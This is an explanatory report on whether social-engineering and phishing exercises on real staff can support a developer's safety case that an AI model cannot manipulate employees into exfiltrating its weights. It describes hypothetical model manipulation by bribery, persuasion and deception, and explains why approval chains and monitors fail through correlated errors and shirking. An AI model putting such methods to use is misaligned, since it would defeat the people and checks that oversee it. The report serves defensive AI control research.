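# Social-engineering exercises as evidence that AI cannot manipulate staff into catastrophe

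## What is the claim, and how could an exercise test it?

Social-engineering exercises are authorised tests in which an organisation tries to deceive, persuade or pressure its own staff, to learn what a real attacker could get out of them. Companies and public bodies mostly run them to prepare for fraudsters, thieves and spies. AI developers also have reason to test against their own models. They use their newest models internally, often before releasing them, and a model with aims of its own might try to get an employee to do what it cannot do itself. A developer may argue that one manipulated employee could not cause a catastrophe, because other people would have to approve. Whether that is true depends on the developer's particular workforce and procedures, and exercises on real staff are one way to check it.

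"Catastrophe" has a fairly definite meaning in this debate. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for harm on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or for a serious disruption of the social and political order.

The worry arises from the everyday use of AI models at work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in an April 2026 risk update that it used Claude Mythos Preview heavily in-house for coding, data generation and other work that the model does with some independence. The update covers the risk that a model will exploit, manipulate or tamper with an organisation's systems or decision-making, for instance by altering the results of safety research. The company did not believe that this model had dangerous goals that would lead it to do so. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026)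 point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require developers of the most advanced models to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round oversight.

### Safety cases

This kind of reasoning usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that using a system in a stated setting keeps risk below a stated level. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Buhl and colleagues name four components: objectives that define "safe enough", arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope that sets the conditions under which all of this holds. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the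 developer shows otherwise.

Many safety cases use a notation of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement such as "the model will not get a copy of its weights out of the company". (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards.) An argument splits the claim into smaller ones and explains why they suffice. In this example, the smaller claims are that the model will not steal its weights by hacking and will not get them out by manipulating staff, and they suffice because it has no other route. Evidence, such as test results and access logs, supports the smallest claims.

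Feakins and colleagues criticise *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), an example argument that an AI system lacks the skill for serious cyberattacks, because one of its claims rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. A developer could easily make the same mistake with an exercise report. If nobody gave way to a tester, that is evidence about the staff and the testers. Applying it to an AI system requires further reasoning about how the system compares with the testers as an attacker.

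Feakins and colleagues also object more broadly that AI safety cases rely on tests at release. They draw a comparison with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development. Test flights without crashes are only part of the argument that an aircraft is safe. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" when a safety case merely rubber-stamps a conclusion. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

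### A framework for manipulation

In July 2025, researchers supported by a Cambridge AI Safety Hub mentorship programme proposed a framework for safety cases about manipulation attacks. In such an attack, an AI system uses deception, persuasion, inducement or threats to try to get staff to act against their employer's interests.

Suppose a developer allows model weights to leave its systems only if an engineer files a request and two colleagues approve it. These three people form an approval chain, the sequence of people who must request, check, approve and carry out a consequential action. Suppose also that the engineer works every day with an AI model whose goal is to get a copy of its weights outside those systems.

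The researchers sort the model's options into incentives, persuasion and deception. Incentives, such as bribery or blackmail, change what the engineer stands to gain or lose. Persuasion influences the engineer's judgement through reasons, or through emotion, social pressure and familiar biases. Deception gives the engineer a false picture, for example by describing the transfer as a routine backup or by omitting a fact that would have made the engineer stop. Some of these methods are harder to catch than others. Someone who reads the transcript will usually notice a threat, but a well-reasoned case for a bad transfer looks much like the help the company wanted from the model, and a monitor can hardly spot a missing fact unless it already has that fact.

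A developer can answer the threat in three ways. In an inability argument, the developer argues that the model could not manipulate the staff even if it tried. In a control argument, the developer argues that safeguards would keep an attempt from doing unacceptable harm, even if the model has both the skill and the intent. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer argues that the model could succeed but would not try. The list comes from earlier work by Clymer and colleagues. According to *Safety case template for frontier AI*, that work also included deference, which means relying on the judgment of other AI systems that have earned trust.

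Delaney and colleagues similarly divide the arguments into those based on means, motive and opportunity. They expect arguments from a lack of means to weaken as models improve. They write that arguments from a lack of opportunity are strongest when the developer regularly tests its controls against an adversary. Social-engineering exercises are tests of that sort, so they fit most naturally in a control argument.

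### The harm-limiting claim

The framework sorts control measures against manipulation into three categories. Detection measures include a second AI system that reads the conversations. Disruption measures include rewording the model's messages to remove emotional pressure. Fortification measures include training that makes staff harder to fool and access rules that limit what a fooled employee can do.

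The harm-limiting claim rests on the access rules. It is the claim that even with one employee fully under the model's influence, the remaining people and controls prevent catastrophe. For the weight-export rule this comes down to a conditional probability. Let E be the event that the engineer does whatever the model wants, and let A and B be the approvals of the two colleagues. The developer concedes E. What has to be small is

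P(A and B | E) = P(A | E) × P(B | A, E).

The last factor, the probability of B once A has happened, may be very high if the second approver signs because the first has signed, or if both believe the same false story. This holds however careful the second approver would have been alone. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail for the same reason. Because that can happen here, the approvers' separate error rates can't be multiplied as if they were independent.

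A multi-person control is any rule that an action cannot go ahead on one person's decision. The main forms are:

- dual approval, where a second person must agree before the action happens, as when a bank requires two signatures on a large transfer;
- separation of duties, where different people hold different steps, so that the clerk who adds a supplier to the accounts cannot also pay its invoices;
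- a quorum, where some minimum number out of a larger group must act together, such as any three of five key-holders to unlock a signing key;
- owner review, where a change to something sensitive needs the consent of the team responsible for it, as with edits to a company's security software.

The weight-export rule mixes these: the engineer cannot approve the request, and one approval is not enough.

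A real counterpart is two-party authorisation for access to model weights, one of more than 100 security controls that Anthropic announced in May 2025. According to the accompanying report, an employee who needs access must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification, and get authorisation from a second party at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic claims only that this makes the compromise of any one user account "less likely" to expose the weights.

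In the same report, Anthropic put "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of the standard. It defined that group to include anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. An engineer with the right to request a weight export would very probably fall within it. So the published standard did not offer protection against the person whom the harm-limiting claim supposes the model has captured. Delaney and colleagues note that sophisticated insiders were still out of scope in the company's risk report of February 2026.

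A further gap is that the harm-limiting claim covers the capture of only one employee. A model in general use inside a company may talk to the engineer and both approvers for months without tiring, and many copies of it can run at once. A developer who relies on the claim therefore also needs some reason to think that the model has not been manipulating the other two.

A risk report can miss this case if it argues separately about AI misbehaviour and insider threats, as Delaney and colleagues ask developers to do. They list a model's powers of persuasion under AI misbehaviour, and multi-party authorisation and training against social engineering under insider threats. A manipulated engineer belongs under both, since the model supplies the motive for an act that relies on the engineer's access.

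### The exercises

Three kinds of exercise bear on the harm-limiting claim. In a phishing simulation, staff receive a harmless imitation of a fraudulent message. In a pretexting test, an authorised tester uses a false identity or story to obtain access, information or an approval. An insider-threat exercise tests whether the organisation stops or notices harmful acts by someone who already has legitimate access. Applied to the weight-export rule, with a dummy file in place of the weights, they might look like this:

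| Exercise | What happens | What the testers count |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing simulation | Engineers and approvers get a fake request to log in | Who clicks, who gives up a password, who reports the message |
| Pretexting test | A tester with an invented role asks for an export or for an approval | Whether a request goes in, and how many approvals follow |
| Insider-threat exercise | A real engineer, by arrangement with management, files a request that has no good reason behind it | Whether the approvers refuse, and whether anyone alerts security |

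Another design, the assumed-breach exercise, starts with one person or account already compromised and measures what the remaining controls stop. It is the closest match to the harm-limiting claim, because a developer making that claim also accepts that someone may be compromised.

Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach a stated goal. The goal has to be explicit because getting an engineer to click on a link is very different from getting two approvals and having the dummy file leave. Only the second corresponds to the catastrophe that the safety case is about.

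Delaney and colleagues ask developers to report penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) that focus on insider scenarios, including insiders who have help from a foreign intelligence service. They propose sending this material to regulators in a confidential annex, because a description of defences can guide an attacker. That seems sensible, but outsiders will then seldom be able to check a developer's account of how its staff performed.

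### From the test to deployment

However realistic, an exercise is a stand-in. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, draw on the philosopher Catherine Elgin for a useful term here. A "felicitous falsehood" is a simplification that is not strictly true but is true enough for the decision in hand, and they want developers to search out the ones in a safety case and defend them. For tests of manipulation, the 2025 framework has four premises that together would justify the stand-in:

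- the test setting is no safer than the real one;
- the people in the test are no harder to fool than the real staff;
- the attacker in the test is at least as able as the AI system;
- the extrapolation from test to deployment is cautious.

If all of them hold, the success rate in the test is an upper bound on the success rate in deployment, and the developer can compare it with the level of risk the safety case allows.

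The researchers envisioned something closer to a laboratory study. Volunteers or small AI models would stand in for employees, and a red team (people playing the attacker) would train a substitute model to manipulate them. Testing real staff in the real approval chain changes which premises are hard to establish.

Testing the real chain helps most with the setting, because it includes the actual deadlines, the actual approval screen and any shortcuts people have come to use. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks in 2025, and a mock-up that follows the written procedure would contain none of those exceptions. Testing the real chain also keeps the access rules in the test, as the harm-limiting claim requires. One of the framework's suggestions for keeping a test conservative is to measure detection and disruption with the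 fortification measures switched off, so that the access rules provide an extra margin in deployment. A developer who makes the harm-limiting claim can't count the access rules as extra margin, because the claim already depends on them.

Even if the exercise uses a real chain, the tester may not approach it the way a model would. The tester may have only a phone call or a few messages to work with, while the model is part of the engineer's daily work and may remember earlier conversations. In that respect the exercise may be safer than deployment, and the developer would have to allow for the difference.

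The exercise also has a clear advantage in testing employees who do not know that a test is under way, because volunteers who know that they are in a study of manipulation become harder to persuade. The framework requires participants to be at least as easy to fool as the most susceptible employee whom the safeguards are meant to protect. Such employees come much nearer to this standard than volunteers do, provided that the exercise reaches everyone who can make or approve requests, not just a convenient few. The researchers doubt that bribery, blackmail and coercion are ethically feasible with human participants, so the results will be better evidence about persuasion and deception than about incentives.

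Extrapolating cautiously from an exercise mostly means accounting for what happens after it. Staff leave and join, the developer deploys a better model, an attacker adapts after failing, and small risks add up over many attempts. The developer can respond by adding a safety margin or running a new exercise, though both have drawbacks.

Using real staff and a real chain does not support the premise about the attacker. If a skilled human tester fails to get two approvals, the developer learns something about what that tester can do within the exercise's time and rules, but not whether the AI system could do better. The framework's remedy is to give the red team information that a real attacker might lack, such as details of the safeguards or non-public facts about the targets, and to document how thoroughly the team tried. The researchers admit that once a system's abilities become comparable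 to those of human experts, it is difficult to justify the claim that the red team's attacks mark the upper bound. Their paper already cited experiments in which language models matched or beat human persuaders.

They propose relying on trustworthiness arguments for such systems instead, but judge the current evidence for those arguments insufficient where a model is highly capable. A developer therefore cannot simply switch arguments when the attacker premise fails. An assumed-breach exercise reduces the difficulty, because testers give the attacker control of one engineer at the start and so need not estimate how persuasive the model would be with that engineer. The difficulty returns with the approvers, because the model may have written the reasons the engineer gives them.

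## What do phishing simulations say about an approval chain?

Several large employers have let researchers analyse their phishing simulations, which covered tens of thousands of people doing their normal work. A developer can learn a good deal from the results about the first person in an approval chain, but much less about the second.

### How a simulation works

A simulation starts with a lure, which is an email containing a false story and a link or an attachment. The security team sends it to staff among their normal mail, often through a commercial platform. Anyone who follows the link lands on a harmless page, and the platform logs the visit. If the page imitates a login form, the platform also logs whether the visitor submits a password. Staff who become suspicious can report the email, in many companies with a button in their mail program. Those who fall for it usually see a page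 explaining what they missed, a practice the industry calls embedded training.

A single campaign has several attack success rates, and they can differ widely. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192,840 simulated phishing emails that a large research university sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Recipients clicked on 12.5% of the emails and reported 5.6%. In the campaigns that recorded passwords, recipients submitted a password in 3.0% of cases.

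### Who gets caught

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,773 employees of a company in logistics, transport, finance and IT for 15 months from July 2019. Some employees fell for simulated phishing emails repeatedly, and the researchers concluded that a significant share will eventually fall for one if the emails keep coming. Surprisingly, employees who received the company's voluntary embedded training became more likely to fall for later emails. One explanation the researchers consider is that the training gave people a false sense that the company's IT security would protect them.

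This contradicted much earlier work. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reported a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. Over eight months in 2023, the centre sent ten different lures to more than 19,500 staff. Employees who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page, or only an error message if they were in the control group. Training reduced failures by just 2%. One likely reason is that people barely looked at it, with more than half of training sessions ending within ten seconds. About 10% of recipients clicked in a typical mailing, but more than 56% of staff clicked at least once during the trial.

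Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, are more hopeful about training, provided that it is compulsory. They studied a European holding company that sent over 13,000 simulated emails to some 1,300 employees of its 20 subsidiaries during 2024. Anyone who clicked, downloaded a file or submitted information had to complete a short course before going back to work. The share of emails that led to such an action fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter. However, the researchers describe no untrained comparison group, so it is hard to know how much of the fall came from training and how much from a change in the lures. Ho and colleagues raise the same objection to earlier studies that reported improvement. Even in this company, 35.5% of employees did something unsafe at least once in the year. New employees made up less than 10% of the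 workforce during hiring periods but accounted for about a quarter of the successful attacks.

On this evidence, a developer should give such training little credit as a fortification measure in a safety case unless a controlled trial on its own staff shows otherwise.

An average rate also hides large differences between people. Hydari and colleagues found that employees who had clicked on one simulated email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not. They estimate that 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points of this gap may arise because the first click, or the training page that followed it, changed how people behaved. They attribute most of the repeat clicking to lasting differences between employees. The weight-export rule depends on one engineer and two approvers, and the company's average could be badly wrong for any of them.

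### How the lure changes the rate

The choice of lure can matter more than any training the employer provides. In the UC San Diego Health trial, the dullest lures caught 1–2% of recipients and others caught more than 30%. Tóth and colleagues used 31 lures, with success rates from zero to 36%. The most successful imitated a notification from the staff's task-tracking software. Only two of the 30 groups of employees received it, so the exact figure may be unreliable, but the next best lure had a success rate of 12.5%.

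A company can therefore get a low click rate by sending unconvincing emails. If it makes the tests harder every year, its click rate may rise even as its staff become more careful.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed the Phish Scale to help with this problem. Slides with which NIST has presented the scale show click rates between 3.2% and 49.3%. According to Dawkins and Jacobs (2023), in the *NIST Phish Scale User Guide*, click and reporting rates don't give a complete picture of an organisation's risk, because some emails are harder to detect than others. The scale rates that difficulty in two parts:

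- **Cues.** The assessor counts features of the email that could give it away, using a list of 23. They include spelling mistakes, a sender's name that hides the real address, and threatening language. An email with fewer cues is harder to detect.
- **Premise alignment.** The assessor scores how well the story fits the recipients' roles, their workplace and current events. A false invoice is a better fit for someone who handles invoices all day.

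Together these give an overall difficulty rating. A 5% click rate is a bad sign if the email was full of mistakes, but may be respectable if it was clean and well aimed. The rating doesn't convert a click rate on an easy email into an equivalent rate on a hard one. It also depends on the assessor's judgement, so Dawkins and Jacobs ask assessors to apply it consistently.

For a developer, the scale is mainly useful for checking whether a simulation was close to hard enough. An AI model that works with the staff every day can write without mistakes and knows which projects they are working on, so its messages would be near the difficult end on both parts of the scale. A low click rate on easy lures is hardly relevant to such a model.

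The scale fits approval requests less well than emails. If a manipulated engineer asks for a weight export, the request comes from a real colleague through the company's usual approval tool, so the approver has no forged address or disguised link to notice. One of the 23 cues is that the message mimics a work process, but every legitimate request in the tool also looks like a work process.

### Emails written by AI models

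People wrote most of the lures in these studies. Two universities have also tested AI-written emails on their staff, which is closer to the threat that a manipulation safety case must address.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) is the larger test of personalised emails. It involved about 7,700 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. For those with a public profile, AI models summarised what was online about them and wrote them individual emails, for about three cents each. Recipients clicked on 10.0% of these emails, compared with 3.7% for a generic email written by AI and 4.1% for a generic email written by a person.

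The researchers describe this as almost a tripling, but personalisation probably explains only part of it. Most of the generic emails went to employees without a public profile, who may be less inclined to click. The study also sent the generic AI email to three control groups of about 100 people who did have profiles, and 5.6% to 7.6% of each group clicked. Compared with those groups, personalisation raised the click rate by about half.

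Several features of the test make it hard to apply the 10.0% to a developer's staff. The university told employees beforehand that a simulation was coming, which should have made them more careful. The researchers also used only modest, openly available models for the personalised emails, and they regard their result as a lower bound on what such attacks can do. On the other hand, the university exempted the emails from its spam filter, which an outside attacker could not count on. However, a model that already talks to staff inside the company would have no such filter to pass.

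A security researcher also wrote personalised emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each target, and 24 of the 99 recipients clicked. Because the sample is small, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the AI's 10.0%. Human writers had also outperformed AI in an earlier laboratory experiment by Heiding and colleagues.

Galiopoulos, Bethany and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing*, looked at emails that seem to come from inside the organisation. They analysed 11 months of simulations on roughly 9,000 employees of a large public university in 2023. Depending on the month, between 2.3% and 26.6% of recipients clicked, and where the university recorded it, between 0.7% and 7.3% entered data on the page that followed. People wrote the lures until October, and GPT-4 wrote those for November. The last two months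 compare as follows:

| Apparent sender and subject | Written by | Clicked | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, about a presentation | Person | 37.5% | 7.7% |
| Supervisor, about a holiday event | GPT-4 | 22.8% | 10.0% |
| Human resources, urgent request | Person | 15.0% | 6.8% |
| University account, new dining options | GPT-4 | 4.0% | 0.2% |

The human-written supervisor email got more clicks, but more people entered data after GPT-4's. The two emails also had different subjects and went out in different months, so the comparison can't show whether the person or GPT-4 writes better. GPT-4 wrote both the most and the least successful emails at getting people to enter data, with a fiftyfold difference between them. A plausible request from one's own supervisor evidently worked far better than news about the menu, whoever wrote it.

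The university trained the 646 people who had entered data in October. In November, 24.5% of the trained people who received one version of GPT-4's supervisor email entered data again, as did 20.7% of those who received the other version, compared with about 10% of all recipients. Galiopoulos and colleagues take this as a sign that the university needs better training. It also fits the finding by Hydari and colleagues that some people are persistently easier to catch.

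Other studies ask people to judge phishing emails that they know are fake. In one of these, *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write emails for 180 working adults in the United States. The participants rated how convincing each email was and chose what they would do with it. With each added level of personal detail, convincingness rose by 2.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the odds that someone chose to open the link rose by 28%.

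These figures are not an attack success rate, because nobody was under attack and, as Francia and colleagues acknowledge, a stated intention to click is not a click. An advantage of their method is that participants could explain their choices. They found emails more believable when the details matched their jobs, and became suspicious when details were wrong or vague. An outside attacker has to guess at such details, but a model with access to the engineer's work would often get them right.

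### From a click to an approval

Suppose that a company sends one lure to 100 employees, that each has a 5% chance of clicking, and that they decide independently. The chance that nobody clicks is 0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.6%. The chance of at least one click is therefore

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

Even at a click rate of 1%, the chance of at least one click among 100 employees would be about 63%. If some employees are more susceptible than others, that chance is slightly higher for the same average rate, as long as they still decide independently. Similarities between employees can lower it, since a lure that bores one of them may bore them all. An attacker can then try another lure, and at UC San Diego Health more than half of the staff clicked at least once across ten lures.

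A developer should therefore assume that someone will be fooled, as it already does when it makes the harm-limiting claim or runs an assumed-breach exercise.

Applying the 5% click rate to each person in the chain assumes that the approvers err independently and counts a click as an approval. For the engineer and two approvers, that calculation would give 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one chance in 8,000.

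Tóth and colleagues happened to include lures that posed as approval requests. One about a "quick approval" succeeded 10.6% of the time, and one about a file awaiting approval 1.8%. But a lure succeeded if the recipient clicked, downloaded something or filled in a form. Nobody had to decide whether a colleague's request was justified, and no second person had to agree.

Approving an export could be safer or less safe than clicking a link. Approval takes more effort, and the approver puts their name to it and knows that checking is part of the job, which should make mistakes rarer. But the approver also lacks the usual warning signs of phishing, and refusing a colleague can be awkward.

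Approvers are also less likely to avoid a bad request simply by overlooking it. In a simulation, an employee who never opens the email counts as having resisted it. At the holding company, the rate of unsafe actions was lowest in August, at 2.8%, when many employees were on holiday. In the university test, 57% of recipients opened the supervisor email written by GPT-4. About 17% of those who opened it entered data, compared with 10% of all recipients. An approval request normally stays open until somebody deals with it, so the 17% figure may be the fairer starting point. For all these reasons, a click rate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on how often an approver will sign a bad request.

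Reporting rates need similar care. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports could reveal a new phishing campaign within minutes. This is one of the more encouraging results in the literature, but it depends on how many people receive the email. At the 5.6% reporting rate in the data of Hydari and colleagues, and again assuming independence, the chance that at least one of 100 recipients reports an email is about 99.7%. If a model targets only three people, such as one engineer and two approvers, the chance falls to about 16%.

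Phishing results bear directly on an approval chain if an attacker can approve a request with a stolen password. Suppose any two of 100 engineers can approve an export, and 3.0% of them would enter their password after a given lure, the rate at the university that Hydari and colleagues studied. If they act independently, the chance that the attacker gets at least two passwords is about 80%. If only two named engineers can approve, the chance of getting both passwords is less than one in a thousand. Keeping the list of approvers short therefore helps a great deal against this kind of theft. So does requiring a physical security key, as Anthropic does for access to its weights, because the attacker can't approve a request with a password alone and has to persuade the approvers themselves.

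## Does a second approver stop what the first lets through?

If two approvers each let through 10% of bad requests, probably more than 1% get past both. The figure would be 1% (10% of 10%) if their mistakes were independent, but both approvers read the same request, often with the same training and under the same deadline. A request good enough to fool one of them is therefore more likely than average to fool the other.

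### Why the error rates do not multiply

Software engineers ran into this problem when they tried to make critical programs more reliable by having several people write the same program separately. The computer runs all the versions and uses the output that most of them agree on, which works very well if the versions fail on different inputs. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out what happens if some inputs are harder than others for every programmer.

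Their mathematics carries over to approvers. Let x be an attack, meaning one particular bad request and the story that supports it. Let θ(x) be the probability that x fools an approver picked at random from the staff. The mean of θ over all attacks, E[θ], is the ordinary error rate, here 10%. If two approvers judge x without influencing each other, it fools both with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all attacks gives

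P(both fooled) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The term (E[θ])² is the 1% from the simple multiplication. Var(θ), the variance of θ, measures how much attacks vary in effectiveness. A variance can't be negative, so the true figure is at least 1%, and it equals 1% only if every attack works equally well.

Suppose instead that one attack in ten is strong and the rest are weak:

| | Share of attacks | Fools one approver | Fools both |
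|---|---|---|---|
| Strong attacks | 10% | 82% | 67% |
| Weak attacks | 90% | 2% | 0.04% |
| All attacks | 100% | 10% | 6.8% |

Each approver still has an error rate of 10%, but 6.8% of attacks now get past both, almost seven times the 1% we get by multiplying the two error rates. The second approver stops only about a third of what the first lets through, because an attack that has fooled one approver is probably strong, and strong attacks usually fool the other too. A third approver would reduce the 6.8% only to 5.5%. Getting below 1% would take twelve approvers, all of whom had to agree.

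These averages assume that attacks are chosen at random. An attacker who knows which attack is strong will use it every time and get past both approvers 67% of the time. This number is more relevant to a safety case about manipulation, because a model that has worked with both approvers for months may have a good idea of what each will accept. Testers may lack this knowledge, and if they try five attacks picked at random from this mixture, there is a 59% chance that none is strong. The approvers will then look much better at stopping attacks than they are.

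Even approvers who rarely make mistakes can be fooled by the same attacks. Eckhardt and Lee warn against treating a low error rate as a sign of independence, because the departure from independence depends on how much the chance of fooling an approver varies between attacks. If one attack in a hundred fools everybody and the other 99 fool nobody, each approver has an error rate of 1%, but a second approver stops nothing that the first lets through.

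Phishing lures vary in how convincing they are, and it would be surprising if bad approval requests did not. How much attacks on approvers vary has to be measured.

### A test with 27 programs

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how θ varies for real programs, so they made up some plausible distributions. In one of them, a single version failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. Under the usual assumption that versions fail independently, five versions would bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion, but with the varying θ it took seventeen.

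Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases.

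Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases. If they had failed independently, we would expect two or more to fail together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. For example, more than one overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. This caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. Attending different universities did not protect the students, since every shared fault the researchers analysed involved programs from both universities. When asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

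Knight and Leveson say that their result applies to one problem and may not extend to others. They conclude that multiple versions of a program may help less than they would if their failures were independent, not that they are useless. Approving a request is not much like writing a program, but the study shows that people can make the same mistakes without any contact, because some parts of a task are hard for everyone. Telling two approvers not to confer would not remove this kind of dependence.

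A developer cannot easily prove that approvers' errors are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. A developer who multiplies approvers' error rates to get a very small chance of catastrophe would face the same difficulty, with far fewer trials to go on.

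### When people rely on one another

The formula leaves out any influence approvers have on each other. Unlike a program, an approver knows that somebody else is checking and may therefore check less carefully.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that more guards could mean less security, for three reasons:

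- **Common-mode error.** One failure can bring down the whole arrangement. For instance, every guard hired is another person who might be working for the attackers.
- **Social shirking.** People make less effort when they believe that others will do the job.
- **Overcompensation.** An organisation that feels well protected takes greater risks.

Sagan's example of the treacherous guard is less of a worry for approvals, as long as everyone must agree, because an additional approver who can only say yes or no doesn't give the attacker a new way in, as a guard with keys and weapons would. Attackers can still defeat such a rule through a common-cause failure, also called a common-mode error, in which the approvers fail for a shared reason, such as a false story that both believe or a bribe to each of them.

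Shirking, where each checker relies on the other, matters more. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) describes two pilots who each had to confirm the identity of some helicopters. One of them couldn't get a clear view and said only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot then assumed that the other had identified them correctly.

Shirking can cancel out the benefit of a second approver. Suppose that a lone approver, knowing that nobody else will check, lets through 10% of bad requests. If two approvers make independent mistakes but each lets through 32% because they rely on the other, about 10% still get past both, and the company has gained nothing. If the two also tend to miss the same requests, a smaller increase in carelessness would cancel out the benefit.

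Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's results depend on the numbers he assumed. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everybody's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. Bunn made a small change by having each additional guard multiply the others' effectiveness by 0.85 instead. The force became more effective than it ever was in Sagan's illustration, and it never collapsed. With a multiplier of 0.95, it became almost 100% effective. No public data showed which version was closer to the truth.

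Even on Sagan's numbers, two guards do better than one, about 84% to 75%, if they otherwise act independently. The harm comes from adding more guards beyond that. Bunn adds that a larger force has enough people for a two-person rule on any task in which a single insider could cause a catastrophe. Such rules are routine in handling nuclear weapons, and he reports that Russian nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule.

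A later simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. This shows that these two mechanisms could work as Sagan described, but the strength of each is an assumption of the simulation.

Bunn suggested getting the missing data from mock break-ins designed by people outside the guard force. He expected these exercises to understate shirking, because guards know when one is taking place and make an effort. An unannounced exercise on approvers doesn't have this weakness, which is a good reason for a developer to run one.

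### Nurses who received a bad order

Hospitals have produced some of the best evidence on how people check someone else's decisions. A doctor chooses a drug and dose, and the nurse who gives it is the last person who can object.

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling published an experiment on 22 nurses who did not know they were taking part. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a researcher, posing as a doctor the nurses had never met, telephoned them on night duty. He ordered twice the maximum labelled dose of an unfamiliar drug and said he would sign the form when he arrived. Hospital rules forbade nurses to give medication on a telephone order, and the drug was not on the ward's approved list. The drug was a placebo, and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before any patient received it.

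Of the 22 nurses, 21 set out to give the overdose. About half later said they had not noticed that the dose was too high. The others had noticed but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. An approver could fail in either way, by not reading the request properly or by reading it and deferring to whoever sent it. A clearer approval screen might help an approver who overlooks a problem but would do little for one who defers.

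The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed if a nurse refused. Staff on the ward were used to breaking the written rule. A developer whose engineers routinely approve urgent exports before the paperwork is complete would be in a similar position.

Hofling's team asked 33 other nurses and student nurses what they would do in this situation, and 31 said they would refuse. The comparison is loose because they were different people from a different hospital, but it is still a reason not to accept a survey of approvers as evidence for a harm-limiting claim.

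Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977, but the caller used the name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew, the drug was the familiar sedative Valium, and the nurses were free to consult colleagues. Only 2 of 18 nurses prepared to give the overdose, compared with 21 of 22 in the original. Both samples are small, but chance is not a plausible explanation for the drop.

The researchers changed all three things at once, so we can't tell how much the colleagues helped. A nurse who knows Valium can recognise an overdose without asking anyone, so knowledge of the drug might account for the whole difference. If knowledge was the cause, a company's approval chain needs approvers who understand what they are approving. If consultation was the cause, it needs approvers who talk to each other, although talking also gives one approver the chance to influence the other.

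A 2020 simulation suggests that having colleagues present is not enough to stop a bad order. Delaloye and colleagues had 48 hospital teams treat a simulated child in an emergency. An actor playing a senior doctor ordered the wrong drug, and 24 teams followed the order, though every team had several trained people who could have objected. Teams were more likely to follow it if their members challenged each other poorly or if the actor behaved more hierarchically. However, these teams were working in an emergency, and an approver who can wait until tomorrow should find it easier to say no.

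### Crews of two

Experiments on automation allow a more direct comparison between one person and two. The psychologist Linda Skitka, working with Kathleen Mosier, studied people who monitor a system with the help of a computer that is usually right. Skitka reports several of these studies in *Automation*, and they measure two kinds of mistake. An omission error occurs when someone misses a problem because the computer did not point it out. A commission error occurs when someone follows the computer's instruction although other instruments contradict it.

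In one study, 144 students flew simulated flights. Half of the crews had one person and half had two. A computer failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. All the students knew that the computer could make mistakes and that their gauges were always accurate.

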